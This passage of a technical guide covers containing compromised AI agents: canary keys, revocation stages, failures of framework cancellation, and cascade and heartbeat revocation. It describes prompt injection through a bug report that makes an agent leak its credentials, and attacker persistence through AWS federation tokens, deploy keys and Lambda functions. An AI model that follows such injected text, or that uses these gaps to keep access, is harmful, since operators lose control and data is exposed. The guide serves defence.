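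Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how an administrator can disable one agent, disable a blueprint (the template for a group of agents) or use an access policy to block logins by every agent in the company. The policy is reversible, and Microsoft recommends running it first in a mode that only reports which logins it would have blocked. An attack leaves no time for a trial, so it makes sense to set up the policy beforehand, leave it in report-only mode and switch it on when needed. Some older agents are registered as ordinary applications without an agent identity, so a policy that covers only agent identities would miss them.

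Many companies have nothing this orderly. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent governance has an off switch problem*, reports a November survey of 214 leaders in which two out of three could not cut off an agent in a single step. The survey came from NewCore, a vendor that benefits commercially from showing that companies need better control of agents' identities, so the exact share should be treated with some caution. At most of the companies, agents could log in with the credentials of the person they worked for, which makes it harder to cut off only the agent.

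Companies that had named an owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to have a one-step switch. Zorz points out that the survey can't show which came first. A company that manages its agents carefully would probably have both. Naming an owner is still worthwhile because responders need someone who can tell them, at any hour, whether an agent's behaviour is normal.

### Planted credentials as an automatic trigger

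A person or an automatic trigger has to operate each of these switches. According to Okta's support page, automatic triggers are planned but not yet available, and customers who need a fast response should set up monitoring alerts and a manual procedure. CrowdStrike describes a separate product that revokes an agent's access when it detects misuse of permissions or an attempt to manipulate the model. An operator should ask how often such a detector is wrong before allowing it to stop agents.

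Alerts from planted credentials should be wrong less often than other alerts. A planted credential, also called a canary, is a fake key that no legitimate task needs, so anyone who uses it is probably an intruder. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested how well canaries work when the intruder is an AI agent. The agents attacked a mock service and tried to export its records, which required a key.

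In the first experiment, a debugging page leaked the real key, and Ghifiardi placed decoys elsewhere on the service. In both sessions that had decoys, a model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored them, read the real key and exported the records in six requests. An attacker who has already found a working key has no reason to explore further.

Ghifiardi then moved the bait to the debugging page itself and compared three versions of the service. A smaller, 4-billion-parameter model attacked each version 20 times.

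| Debugging page | Successful exports | Attackers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Supplies a planted key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak prevented every export, so there were none left for the planted key to prevent. The key did provide a way to identify the attacker and block its later requests. This worked in every session but one, in which the model tried a key the service didn't recognise and then ran out of turns.

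With only 20 sessions per version, the true success rate against either protected version could still be as high as 16%. The instructions also specified which pages the model should look at, so an attacker without that help would probably find the bait less often than 19 times in 20.

Cutting off an attacker matters more when the attacker has another way in, as in the third experiment, where Ghifiardi deliberately gave the attacker a valid token. The attacker then logged in to a decoy server, which raised an alert, and the gateway in front of the service blocked the attacker while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The first refused export came at most 303 milliseconds after the login began. An earlier version of the gateway took up to 266 milliseconds. These results show that an alert can stop one client without disturbing another, but two measurements on a quiet test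 system can't show how long the response would take under load.

The 303 milliseconds also don't include the wait for the attacker to use the planted key. In a later run with several attacking agents, the gateway blocked three of them between 39 and 59 seconds after they received the key, because they didn't try it sooner. It refused all 58 of their later requests.

In another run, a legitimate agent triggered a false alarm. It had the correct key in its instructions, but it visited the debugging page, used the planted key it found there instead, and lost its access. A person or an ordinary program with a working key would be unlikely to do this. In a different run, with the 9.7-billion-parameter model, the legitimate agent saw the planted key but didn't use it. These were single runs, so they don't establish a false-alarm rate or show how the much larger commercial models would behave, either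 as attackers or as legitimate agents.

Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence, and keeping the response narrow and reversible. The gateway accordingly blocked a client for 15 minutes. Ghifiardi calls this block a revocation, but it is closer to a suspension as defined in the table, since the client's access returns.

An operator with a broker could plant a fake key in the agent's environment variables, where the real keys used to be. An attacker who copies the variables would probably try it. The first experiment suggests this works only after the operator has removed the real keys, because an attacker who finds both may not try the fake one.

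### False alarms and deliberate triggers

The argument for automatic triggers is that people are too slow. *The AI agent kill switch problem* (Livingston, 2026) describes a growing gap between the speed of AI attacks and that of identity controls, and reports that 41% of organisations say an AI agent has led to a security incident. That figure shows that incidents are common, but not how many of them a faster response would have stopped. A better argument is that an attacker making 100 calls a second can make about 30 calls in 303 milliseconds and 30,000 in five minutes. Very few companies can wake an engineer and get a decision in under five minutes.

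But an automatic trigger saves time only after an alert. In Cloudflare's 2023 intrusion, it would have saved about half an hour out of nine days.

False alarms are the main cost. Suppose 20 agents each make 10,000 calls a day, and a detector wrongly flags one call in 100,000. That produces two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If the company has one real compromise a year and the detector catches it, only about 0.14% of alerts are real. At $200 per false alarm, automatic suspensions would cost $146,000 a year to prevent $20,000 of harm. Suspending agents only when they use a planted key would cost $2,400 a year for the same benefit if a healthy agent used the key once a month, and about 8% of alerts would be real.

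By the earlier formula, an alert from the planted key can trigger a suspension automatically, while the detector's alerts should go to a person or be held until there is a second sign of trouble. Neither alert alone comes close to the 71% needed to close the broker. These results depend heavily on the assumed numbers. For example, if a compromised agent could make a $5 million payment, even the detector's alerts would justify suspending it.

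An attacker might also set off an automatic trigger on purpose, to disrupt a company by shutting down its agents. The most direct way is to forge the alert. Ghifiardi's gateway guarded against this by accepting alerts only from the decoy server's verified address and refusing instructions that had an invalid signature, were more than 30 seconds old or repeated an earlier one. It also ignored an address header that clients can easily fake, because an attacker could otherwise get someone else blocked by using the bait under that person's address.

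These checks can't stop a genuine alert that the attacker has provoked. An attacker could hide instructions in a popular web page that cause every agent reading it to use the planted key, and the broker would suspend one healthy agent after another. The operator can limit the damage by allowing, say, two automatic suspensions in ten minutes and sending any further alerts to a person. However, an attacker who has really compromised five agents would then keep three of them until someone responds. That risk is reasonable for agents that can do little harm per call. For agents that can move money or delete data, the operator may prefer to suspend the agent on every alert and accept the outages.

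A suspension that ends automatically after 15 minutes limits the outage if the alert is false and nobody is available to lift it, but an attacker with a stolen token can wait and try again. Suspensions should therefore last until a person lifts them, except for agents whose absence would be dangerous.

### An incident from alert to restoration

The following invented incident involves the software-maintenance agent, with its three services and its limit of 50 customer records per clock hour. The agent is one of 20, and the operator has planted a fake database key in its environment variables.

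| Time | Event | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent reads a bug report with hidden instructions and posts its environment variables in a public reply | Nobody yet |
| 14:05 | A thief copies the agent token and the fake key, and starts calling the broker from another computer | Nobody yet |
| 14:20 | The thief tries the fake key, and the broker suspends the agent within a second | Automatic rule |
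| 14:24 | The engineer on call answers the alert, saves the log and sees calls from two computers | Engineer |
| 14:27 | The engineer revokes all the agent's tokens and blocks new ones | Engineer |
| 14:32 | The engineer finds that two other agents read the same bug report, and suspends both | Engineer |
| 15:10 | The log shows no unusual calls from either agent, and neither has posted its variables, so both return to work | Engineer and the agents' owners |
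| 10:00 the next day | The maintenance agent gets a new token on a rebuilt machine, after checks for anything the thief left behind | Security lead and the agent's owner |

The thief had access to three services for 15 minutes, or 45 service-minutes. If the broker had waited for the engineer, the thief would have had access for 22 minutes, or 66 service-minutes. The automatic rule therefore cut the time the thief could send mail and propose code changes by seven minutes. It did not change the number of customer records at risk, because the limit of 50 applied until 15:00 in either case.

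The log showed that two agents had read this bug report, so the engineer suspended just those two. The other 17 agents that read bug reports kept working. If the log had been incomplete, the engineer would have had good reason to revoke the whole class.

If the alert had been false, the engineer could have lifted the suspension at 14:27, and the agent would have lost seven minutes of work. A mistake does little enough harm that the engineer doesn't need a manager's permission to keep the agent suspended or to revoke its tokens.

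The rules for who may act should make it easier to remove access than to restore it. A workable division is:

- The automatic rule may suspend an agent but may not revoke tokens or lift a suspension. An attacker who gains control of the rule can then cause an outage but can't regain access.
- The engineer on call and the agent's owner may each suspend the agent or revoke its tokens without asking anyone.
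- The security lead, or a named deputy when the lead is away, decides whether to revoke a class of agents or close the broker.
- Restoring access takes two people, one who knows what the agent should be doing and one who has examined the incident. No agent may approve its own return or another agent's.

These people also need the matching permissions in each product. Microsoft requires one administrator role to disable a single agent and another to block them all, and several of GitHub's emergency actions require the enterprise owner. If the only person with the required role is asleep, the written procedure will be of little use. The operator should check every shift's permissions in advance and include a night shift in at least one drill.

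## Checking that the revocation took effect

In the hypothetical incident, the engineer revoked the maintenance agent's tokens at 14:27. A control panel would normally report success within a second, but that message only confirms that the issuer accepted the request. The thief loses access only when every enforcement point rejects the token, which may happen later or not at all.

The OAuth success codes described earlier, including the 204 in Parecki's proposal, prove no more than that.

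### Deleted Google keys that kept working

Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured how long one common kind of key works after it is deleted. Leon, who works for the security company Aikido, created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second with it until none had succeeded for several minutes. Over ten trials, the last successful request came about 8 to 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. Google had stated in its console that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests".

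Google's servers started refusing the deleted key at different times. One minute after the deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. An operator who sent a single test request at that point in the second trial would have had a 95% chance of being refused, and might have concluded that the key no longer worked anywhere. At that success rate, if each request reaches a random server, the operator needs 59 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The result also depends on where the test runs. In a separate experiment with machines in three regions, the median success rate was 22% from Singapore and about 49% from the United States and Europe.

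Other Google credentials stopped working much sooner, with service account keys taking about 5 seconds and a newer type of Gemini key about a minute. An operator therefore has to measure each type of credential separately. Google at first declined to fix the longer delay, then reopened Leon's report as a top-priority bug on 22 May 2026, so the figures may have changed. Leon advises treating deletion of the slower keys as a 30-minute operation.

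An attacker who has only an agent token for a proxy broker never holds a downstream key. The delay matters when a downstream key has leaked or when the broker gives keys to agents.

### Six stages of a revocation

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) divide a revocation into six stages in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. In the system they consider, an issuer sends a notice to one or more receivers, and each receiver passes it to several gateways (their term for enforcement points). Each gateway keeps its own copy of the agent's permission.

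| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0: recorded | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Nobody else knows about it |
| C1: queued | The sender has saved a notice for delivery | The notice may never arrive |
| C2: acknowledged | The receiver has confirmed delivery | The receiver may fail to save the notice |
| C3: stored | The receiver has verified and saved the notice | The notice may not reach the gateways |
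| C4: enforced | Every gateway has saved the refusal and returned a receipt | A call that a gateway admitted earlier may still finish |
| C5: no effect observed | No forbidden action has taken effect through any gateway during a set period | A later call, or one through an unlisted gateway, may succeed |

By their definition, a revocation is complete only if the issuer has recorded it and every gateway has reached both C4 and C5. Evidence for C5 has to come from outside the gateway, such as from the files or database rows that a successful call would change. A call that only reads data changes neither, so an operator worried about stolen data also needs the service's access log.

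Liu and colleagues prove that evidence from stages C0 to C3 alone can't establish whether a revocation is complete. Suppose the same revocation happens in two systems, with identical records for those stages. In the first, every gateway receives the notice and rejects the agent's calls. In the second, the connection between a receiver and one gateway fails, and that gateway lets a call through. A monitor that sees only C0 to C3 must give the same result for both systems, so it either wrongly reports the second revocation as complete or fails to confirm the first.

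The proof doesn't apply if gateways refuse calls whenever they lose contact, as in Legant's optional mode. An operator could then rely on the age limit for the list of revoked tokens, without needing a receipt, as long as the age check works. A broker that looks up every token in one shared store avoids most of the problem because it has no notices to deliver. The operator still has to confirm that every copy of the broker reads that store and doesn't reuse old results.

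Waiting for receipts from every gateway helps, but it isn't enough either. Liu and colleagues applied three rules to eight test scenarios, only one of which was a completed revocation. A rule that accepted C3 as proof wrongly declared the other seven complete. A rule that accepted C4 made five such mistakes, for example when a call had taken effect despite the receipts. The full rule made none. They designed the scenarios to test their own monitor, so the results show what kinds of mistake can happen but not how common they are.

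### Cutting one path after the revocation was stored

To test the gap between C3 and C4, Liu and colleagues built a system of 16 cloud machines with eight gateways. Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver controlled four gateways. After each revocation, the researchers sent the same 225 calls, each of which would create a file or database row if it succeeded. They counted successes by inspecting the file server and the database.

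With normal delivery, the gateways refused every call. The researchers then added a firewall rule that blocked only the second receiver's connections to its four gateways. The receiver still acknowledged and stored each revocation, so Keycloak's records looked normal. But its gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, and all 112 took effect. Once the researchers removed the rule, the missing notices arrived and the gateways refused all 225 calls again.

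The researchers repeated this sequence 30 times, then 30 more times on a second set of 16 machines, and 112 of the 225 calls succeeded every time. This is strong evidence that the broken connection caused the failure. But the 49.78% success rate follows from the layout, because the second receiver controlled half the gateways and the researchers had assigned 112 calls to those gateways. If the fault had cut off a single gateway, about 28 calls, or 12%, would have succeeded. The experiment shows the effect of breaking such a connection but doesn't measure how often this happens in real systems.

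Keycloak treats a revocation notice as delivered once the receiver acknowledges it, so it does not send the notice again. An operator can fix this fault by having the sender keep each notice open until every gateway returns a receipt. The sender can then retry and raise an alert when a receipt is missing.

A further test used a live agent, which could react to refusals. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini and worked on ten file and database tasks. The researchers revoked its access after its first tool call. With normal delivery, it made 31 more calls over 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. With the broken connection, it made 344 more calls over 20 runs. All of them got through, and they changed files or data 145 times.

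The agent usually gave up when the gateways refused its calls, so it made far fewer of them. A thief's script might keep trying for hours, so a small number of refused calls doesn't show that the revocation mattered little. The agent completed only 4 of its 60 tasks, including runs with no revocation. The results are therefore evidence of whether calls get through, not of how much useful or harmful work a capable agent could finish.

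### Pausing or cancelling the agent instead

Agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, have their own stop controls. They can cancel a run, end it after a time limit, or pause it until a person approves an action. An operator might hope to use one of these controls instead of revoking the token.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the controls in six frameworks: LangGraph, LangGraph's JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The basic tests used fixed programs without a model, so any failure came from the framework. In all six, an action could still take effect after the framework reported the run as cancelled. In the Python frameworks, this happened when a tool was running on a background thread, which the cancellation didn't interrupt.

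Approval pauses failed in the five frameworks that have them. (CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after the tool has run.) If an agent requests two actions at once and one needs approval, the framework pauses that one but may carry out the other before the person clicks "reject". In one demonstration, a web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the rejection.

Khan also ran live models in LangGraph on three tasks likely to produce such parallel requests. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened in 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. Whenever a model requested the actions in parallel, the second one took effect, so the differences reflect how often each model planned its work that way. The failure is probably much rarer in ordinary use. On a public benchmark of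 customer-service tasks, none of the 71 batches of calls that included an action needing approval also included a harmless lookup, the combination that Khan's main tests measured. GPT-4o did sometimes request two changes at once.

Khan's remedy was a separate program that had to approve each action before the tool carried it out. With this program in place, no action took effect during a pause in any of the 1,200 runs. A broker works for the same reason. A background thread may keep running after a cancellation, but the broker will refuse its next call because the token has been revoked, so the order in which the framework stops its threads no longer matters.

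Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, isolated the effect of that refusal in a simulation. A worker program prepared an action, acknowledged an order to cancel and then submitted the action anyway. The simulated service accepted it in both trials with cancellation alone. It also accepted the action in a trial where the issuer had withdrawn the worker's authority but the service was not yet enforcing the change. Once the service enforced the withdrawal, it refused the same action in both trials. The simulation was tiny, but the worker behaved identically in each case, so only enforcement at the service can explain the refusals.

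Cancelling a tool call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has similar limits. Under the draft MCP specification, a server may ignore a cancellation if it can't cancel the request, and the notice may arrive after the work is done. According to *Cancellation*, MCP's guide for Ruby developers, the software doesn't forcibly end a tool's code, so the tool has to check for the cancellation and stop itself. The specification also states that servers should not reply to a cancelled request, so an operator who receives no reply can't tell whether the action happened.

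These controls, like killing the agent's process, may fail against an attacker who controls the host, and they don't stop an attacker from using a copied token. Stopping the agent still makes sense, but the revocation should come first.

### Calls already in progress

If a call passes the token check just before the token is revoked, it can still take effect afterwards, even if every enforcement point now refuses new calls. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) demonstrated this in several widely used systems by pausing a request after its permission check, removing the permission and then letting the request continue.

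In Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, a new request failed once the permission was gone, but the paused request still saved its data in all 30 trials. In Kafka, which stores and forwards streams of messages, Santos-Grueiro waited until every server had applied the change, and the earlier request still wrote its message afterwards. Kafka had in effect reached C4, which is why C5 needs separate evidence. A status display can hide the same problem. In NATS, another messaging system, the counters for stored and pending messages read zero while a program that had already received a message could still act on it, and it did so in all 30 trials.

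Santos-Grueiro deliberately held back the requests, so the trials show that late effects can occur but not how often. Santos-Grueiro also tested two remedies that a broker can use.

In Kubernetes, checking the permission again just before saving blocked the late request in all 30 trials. A broker needs a second check wherever a call can wait. In Hartman's proposed design, a reviewer has up to five minutes to approve a risky request. If the broker checks the token only when the request arrives, and the operator revokes it a minute later, a reviewer who approves the request in the fourth minute would still release the attacker's call. The broker should check the token again immediately before it inserts the downstream key.

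A few calls will still pass the second check before the revocation and finish after it. For Kafka, Santos-Grueiro's remedy was to track each request until it finished. A revocation first blocked new requests under the old permission, then waited for earlier requests that depended on it, and only then reported success. In 10 trials, no forbidden write followed the success message. A cruder version that waited for every request on the server delayed unrelated work in all four test runs. The full version reduced Kafka's throughput by 15% to 19% in a small test system, so an operator should measure the slowdown before using it on a busy broker.

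A broker can track calls in progress by opening a log entry when it admits a call and closing the entry when the service replies. After a revocation, the agent's open entries mark the calls still in progress. Each call ends as completed, failed or unknown, and someone has to look up the unknown ones in the service's own records.

The broker should close its connection to the agent at once. If the call makes a change, such as a payment, the broker should keep its separate connection to the service open long enough to receive the result. Closing that connection might not stop the payment, and the operator would not know whether it went through. A large export has no useful result to wait for, so the broker should close both connections and cancel the export at the service if it can.

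Some connections stay open for hours and carry many commands. If the broker checks the token only when such a connection opens, an agent can keep using the connection after its token is revoked. The broker has to check the token on each command or close the connection when it processes the revocation.

### Testing one revocation

A responder needs the revoked token to test whether it still works. The broker should store only a hash of the token, so it may not have the token itself, but the copy of the agent's disk saved at the start of the response may contain it. If the token works only with a private key, the responder needs that key too. Without it, the broker will refuse the call because the proof of the key is missing, even if the revocation failed.

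The test can run in this order:

1. List every enforcement point that might accept the token. Include each copy of the broker in each region, and each service that accepts tokens the broker has minted.
2. Choose a harmless call for each service, such as reading a marked test record. If the agent could also make changes, add a write to a marked test file, because reads and writes may take different routes.
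3. Send the calls with the revoked token to each enforcement point at its own address. A load balancer, which spreads calls among the copies, might send every test to the same one.
4. Send the same calls with a healthy test agent's token. They should succeed. If they fail too, the service may simply be down, and the refusals in step 3 prove nothing.
5. Read the reason for each refusal in the broker's log. A call that exceeded a rate limit or had a formatting error would have failed anyway.
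6. Close the agent's open connections and account for each call that the broker had already forwarded.
7. Compare each service's log with the broker's, starting from the moment of revocation. The machines' clocks need to agree closely. Liu and colleagues required them to be within 10 milliseconds of each other.
8. Confirm that every other agent has made a successful call since the revocation. An agent that happened to be idle needs a test call of its own.

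The test should run for longer than the system's longest possible revocation delay. For a broker that relies on a denylist with a delay of up to 15 seconds, a minute is reasonable. An operator who has also deleted a Google key of a type that Leon tested should keep watching for half an hour. If the operator can't reach each server separately, as with Google, one refusal isn't enough, so the test should send dozens of calls from more than one region.

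One round takes nine calls with the revoked token and nine with the healthy one for the maintenance agent, assuming three services and, say, three copies of the broker. A script can send them in a few seconds, and should label them so that nobody mistakes them for the attacker's.

The result of the check can be complete, incomplete or unknown. Zhu and Wang use three similar verdicts and never treat missing evidence as success just because a time limit has passed. If an enforcement point doesn't respond, its result is therefore unknown. It may have crashed, or it may be accepting the attacker's calls over a connection that the responder can't reach. The safest response is to disconnect the enforcement point from the services until someone can test it.

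A call that succeeded after the revocation still counts as a violation, even if a later call is refused. Liu and colleagues' monitor keeps such a violation on record even when the missing receipt arrives afterwards. The responder has to find out what the call did and how many similar calls succeeded.

### Regular drills

Lane (2026), in *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works*, summarises an essay in which Michał Piszczek proposes measuring "Revocation Completion Time", the time from the decision to revoke until the last route covered by the policy stops working. The figure means little without a list of those routes, because a test that covers 99% of them has still failed if the other 1% leads to the payment service.

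The average delay across copies of a broker can understate how long a revoked token keeps working. If three copies accept their last call 0, 4 and 41 seconds after a revocation, the average is 15 seconds, but the revocation takes 41 seconds to complete. An attacker who finds the slowest copy and makes 100 calls a second gets about 4,100 calls through.

A single drill can also show an unusually short delay by luck. If enforcement points download a denylist, for example, the delay depends on how soon the next download comes. The operator should repeat the test at random times. A script can revoke a test agent's token once an hour without disturbing real work, and the results will apply to other agents as long as the test agent uses the same enforcement points. Hourly tests give about 720 measurements a month, enough to report the median, the slowest 1% and the maximum. Twelve successful monthly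 drills would be much weaker evidence, because a system that fails one time in four could pass all twelve.

Besides the completion time, each drill should record how many calls succeeded after the revocation, how many in-progress calls ended with an unknown outcome, and how many healthy agents lost access. The script should send its calls close together, since a test that calls once a second can't detect a delay of 0.3 seconds.

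Piszczek also recommends repeating the test with deliberate faults, such as a lost notice, a restarted service, a wrong clock or an unavailable list of revoked tokens. These faults matter because an ordinary drill would have passed in Liu and colleagues' system until the connection broke. It is best to try them first on a copy of the system that handles no real data. The hourly script doesn't test whether people know what to do, so staff should also run the whole procedure by hand a few times a year.

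| What the drill shows | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the broker keeps accepting the token | It never received the revocation | Take it out of service, then repair delivery |
| Every copy accepts the token for a while, then refuses it | Copies store old answers or download the list too rarely | Shorten the interval, or look up the token on every call |
| Calls to one address succeed and fail at random | A load balancer is sending some calls to an outdated copy | Test each copy at its own address |
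| New calls fail, but an open connection still works | The broker checks the token only when a connection opens | Check every command, or close connections on revocation |
| The broker refuses every call, but a service's log shows new ones | Someone is using a downstream key or a minted token directly | Disable that credential at the service |
| A copy accepts the token again after a restart | It kept the revocation only in memory | Save revocations to disk, and load them before accepting calls |
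| Other agents lose access too | They share the token, or the revocation covered too much | Give each agent its own token, and correct the rule |
| The healthy test agent's calls fail | The service or the broker is down | Fix the fault and repeat the drill |

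## Finding what survives the revoked token

Once every enforcement point refuses the agent token, an attacker can't make new calls with it. But the attacker may already have used it to set up other ways to act, such as a new key at the code host or a nightly job. Any that survive revocation are residual authority, and the operator has to find and remove them at the services themselves.

### Searching the logs for what the agent created

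The broker's log is the best place to start because it records which agent made each call. If several agents share a downstream key, the service's own log records all their calls under that key. The responder can list every call in which the compromised agent changed something, then look up each one in the service's log to see what it created.

The search should start at the earliest time the compromise could have happened. In the example incident, that is when the agent read the malicious bug report. A search that started from the alert, 20 minutes later, would miss everything the thief did.

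| What survives | Why it still works | What to look for | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key or account the agent created | The service accepts it without the agent token | New keys, users, passwords and permission policies | Delete it, along with anything it created |
| An OAuth grant to an outside application | The application has its own tokens | Newly authorised applications | Revoke the grant and its refresh tokens |
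| A webhook, which sends data to a web address when an event occurs | The service sends the data by itself | New webhooks and changed addresses | Delete it, and treat the data it sent as stolen |
| A scheduled job | It runs under its own identity | New or changed schedules and functions | Disable it, then check its past runs |
| A queued message | Another program acts on it with its own credentials | Messages from the agent with no recorded result | Pause the queue and remove them |
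| Changed code | It runs with the permissions of whoever runs it | Commits, proposed changes and build settings | Reverse the change and rebuild the software |
| A sub-agent | It has its own token | Token requests that name the agent as parent | Revoke the sub-agent's authority too |

A key found this way may have created another key, so the responder should repeat the search for each new credential until no more turn up.

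Whether a service deletes the credentials created with a token can depend on the type of token and how it is revoked. On GitHub, for example, a deploy key gives a program access to a single repository. GitHub deletes the deploy keys created with a personal access token when someone deletes that token, but not when someone regenerates it, so an operator who rotates the token by regenerating it would leave an attacker's deploy key working. Revoking an OAuth app's token also deletes the deploy keys created with it, but revoking a user's token for a GitHub App does not. If an organisation's owner revokes a member's fine-grained personal access token, GitHub still accepts any SSH keys (login keys for Git and remote machines) created with the token.

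A broker removes even this limited protection, because revoking the agent token leaves the downstream token in place and so doesn't trigger GitHub to delete the deploy keys. The operator avoids rotating the downstream token but has to find those keys by hand.

Temporary sessions in Amazon's cloud can also outlast the keys used to open them. An attacker with valid keys and enough permissions can open such a session by calling an operation named GetFederationToken. According to CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation*, responders should therefore attach a policy that denies the user every action, in addition to deactivating the user's keys. If the attacker had a key for the root user, who controls the whole account, containment is much harder and may not always be possible.

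Datadog Security Labs investigated another AWS intrusion, in which the attacker created a user called "Secret" and logged in with a password. Datadog suggests looking for new or changed login profiles, which let users log in with passwords, and for policies that grant full administrative or email access. Rapid7's *Investigating Persistence Mechanisms in AWS* adds Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs in response to events. An attacker can use one to keep access long after the company has closed the incident.

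Narrow permissions make the search much shorter. With the limits suggested earlier, the maintenance agent can't create keys, webhooks or scheduled jobs. The responder still has to examine the agent's proposed changes, including rejected ones. Many companies run automated tests on a change before anyone approves it, so the attacker's code may already have run with the test system's credentials.

### Copied data and completed actions

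Copied data stays with the attacker, so the responder can only work out what the agent read, rotate any secrets in it and warn the people affected. If the broker's log records the size of each reply, it gives an upper limit on how much data was copied.

Revoking the token also does not undo a completed payment or deletion. Zhu and Wang treat reversing one, such as by issuing a refund or restoring a backup, as a separate task that needs its own authorisation. An agent should not do this automatically after a compromise, since an attacker might have altered the records that determine who gets the refund.

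### Cascade revocation through three agents

Suppose the maintenance agent asks a testing agent to check its code, and the testing agent asks a reporting agent to summarise the results. Each agent has its own token at the broker. If the operator revokes only the maintenance agent's token, the other two agents keep working, possibly on the attacker's instructions.

Cascade revocation removes an agent's authority together with all the authority it passed on. A broker that records which agent delegated work to which can do this in order:

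1. Mark the maintenance agent as revoked and refuse its requests for new tokens or new sub-agents.
2. Find the testing agent in the record and revoke the authority it received from the maintenance agent.
3. Do the same for the reporting agent, and continue until the chain ends.
4. Return a list of every agent and token affected.

The broker has to revoke access from the top down. If it started with the reporting agent, the testing agent could create a replacement before losing its own access.

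The lower agents may still make calls while the revocation travels down the chain. This happened even with immediate notification in Parakhin's banking simulation, which had three levels of delegation. The broker can avoid the delay by checking all of an agent's ancestors on every call. One change to the maintenance agent's status then blocks new calls from all three agents at once.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a central record of this kind for agents that rewrite their own software. The record lists the parent of each new version of an agent, and the broker checks the full ancestry before a protected action. A descendant that was offline during the revocation therefore loses its access at its next checked call. The prototype made the expected decision in all 64 test runs, which covered 32 situations through two interfaces.

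According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), such records depend mainly on coordination. One broker with one database has little to coordinate. Coordination is harder when the agents are at two companies, because neither company may have the whole record.

Putting the delegation history in the token is a partial answer. In a draft standard by Yakung (2026), *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, each delegation narrows the permissions, adds one to a counter and produces a credential that can't outlive its parent. The draft expired in September 2026, but its limit on credential lifetimes is a useful fallback for any broker. If the maintenance agent's token expires at 15:00, a descendant that revocation missed can't use its inherited authority after that.

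*OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) proposes a standard request for starting a cascade. The operator sends the authorisation server an agent's name, a reason and a depth. A depth of 0 revokes only the named agent, and −1 revokes every descendant. The request can also suspend an agent for a set time or remove some of its permissions. The server replies with the number of agents and tokens it revoked and a list of failures, which is more useful than the bare success code in the 2013 OAuth standard.

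The draft is unfinished, though. Its security section contains only "TBD", and the same error can mean that an agent doesn't exist or has already been revoked. It also has no rule for an agent with two parents. The draft expired on 29 October 2026, so operators shouldn't expect products to support it.

### Heartbeat credentials

A central record works only if the enforcement points can reach it. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a method that works without this connection. The parent agent regularly signs a short message, called a heartbeat, containing the current time period. To make a call, a sub-agent presents a recent heartbeat and signs a random challenge with its own key. The enforcement point checks both signatures and the heartbeat's age, using only its clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key.

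To revoke the sub-agents, the operator stops the parent's heartbeats. The sub-agents lose access when their last heartbeat becomes too old:

Longest delay = maximum heartbeat age + time between heartbeats + clock error

At the recommended settings, the parent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and enforcement points accept each one for 30 seconds, so the maximum delay is 40 seconds plus any clock error. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. When an enforcement point's clock ran 30 seconds slow, the delay rose to 70 seconds.

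Deochake also tested five agents running on GPT-4o mini. With ordinary one-hour OAuth tokens, they made 175 more calls in about 45 seconds after the parent stopped, and could have continued for almost an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in about 12 seconds, then none. In a larger test with 49 agents on four levels, stopping the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds, under the test's 20-second limit.

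Deochake calculates that heartbeats shorten the longest delay before revocation takes effect 90-fold, from an hour to 40 seconds. The comparison assumes that nobody checks the OAuth token's status before it expires. A broker that looks up the token on every call refuses the first call after revocation, so adding heartbeats would make revocation slower. Heartbeats make more sense at a remote site that loses its connection, where the alternative is to stop every agent or trust old permissions.

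Lost heartbeats can also interrupt healthy agents, but not often. In a simulation that dropped 10% of heartbeats at random, enforcement points refused 0.15% of legitimate attempts. A real outage may drop many in a row, which would stop every sub-agent.

The method is weakest when an attacker controls the parent. An attacker who has the parent's signing key can keep producing heartbeats, and the operator then has to contact every enforcement point to block the key. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware, but if the attacker controls the host, this has the same weakness as it does for sender-constrained tokens. It would be safer for the broker to produce the heartbeats, because the operator could then stop them without the agent's cooperation.

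The published checks also cover only the immediate parent's heartbeat. If the operator stops the maintenance agent but a hijacked testing agent keeps signing heartbeats, the reporting agent could apparently keep its access. The agents in the 49-agent test weren't trying to evade the cascade, so an operator should repeat the test with an agent in the middle that refuses to stop.

### Agents with more than one parent

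Suppose a release agent, which prepares new versions of the software, also uses the testing agent. The maintenance and release agents each have independent permission to do so. If the operator revokes everything below the maintenance agent, the testing and reporting agents stop working for the release agent too, although nobody withdrew its permission.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, avoid this by revoking a single delegation, called an edge. They treat the agents as a network in which each edge passes authority from one agent to another. An agent keeps its authority if at least one valid path still connects it to an original source:

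Agents to revoke = agents with a valid path before the change − agents with a valid path after it

If the operator withdraws the maintenance agent's delegation, the testing and reporting agents still have access through the release agent.

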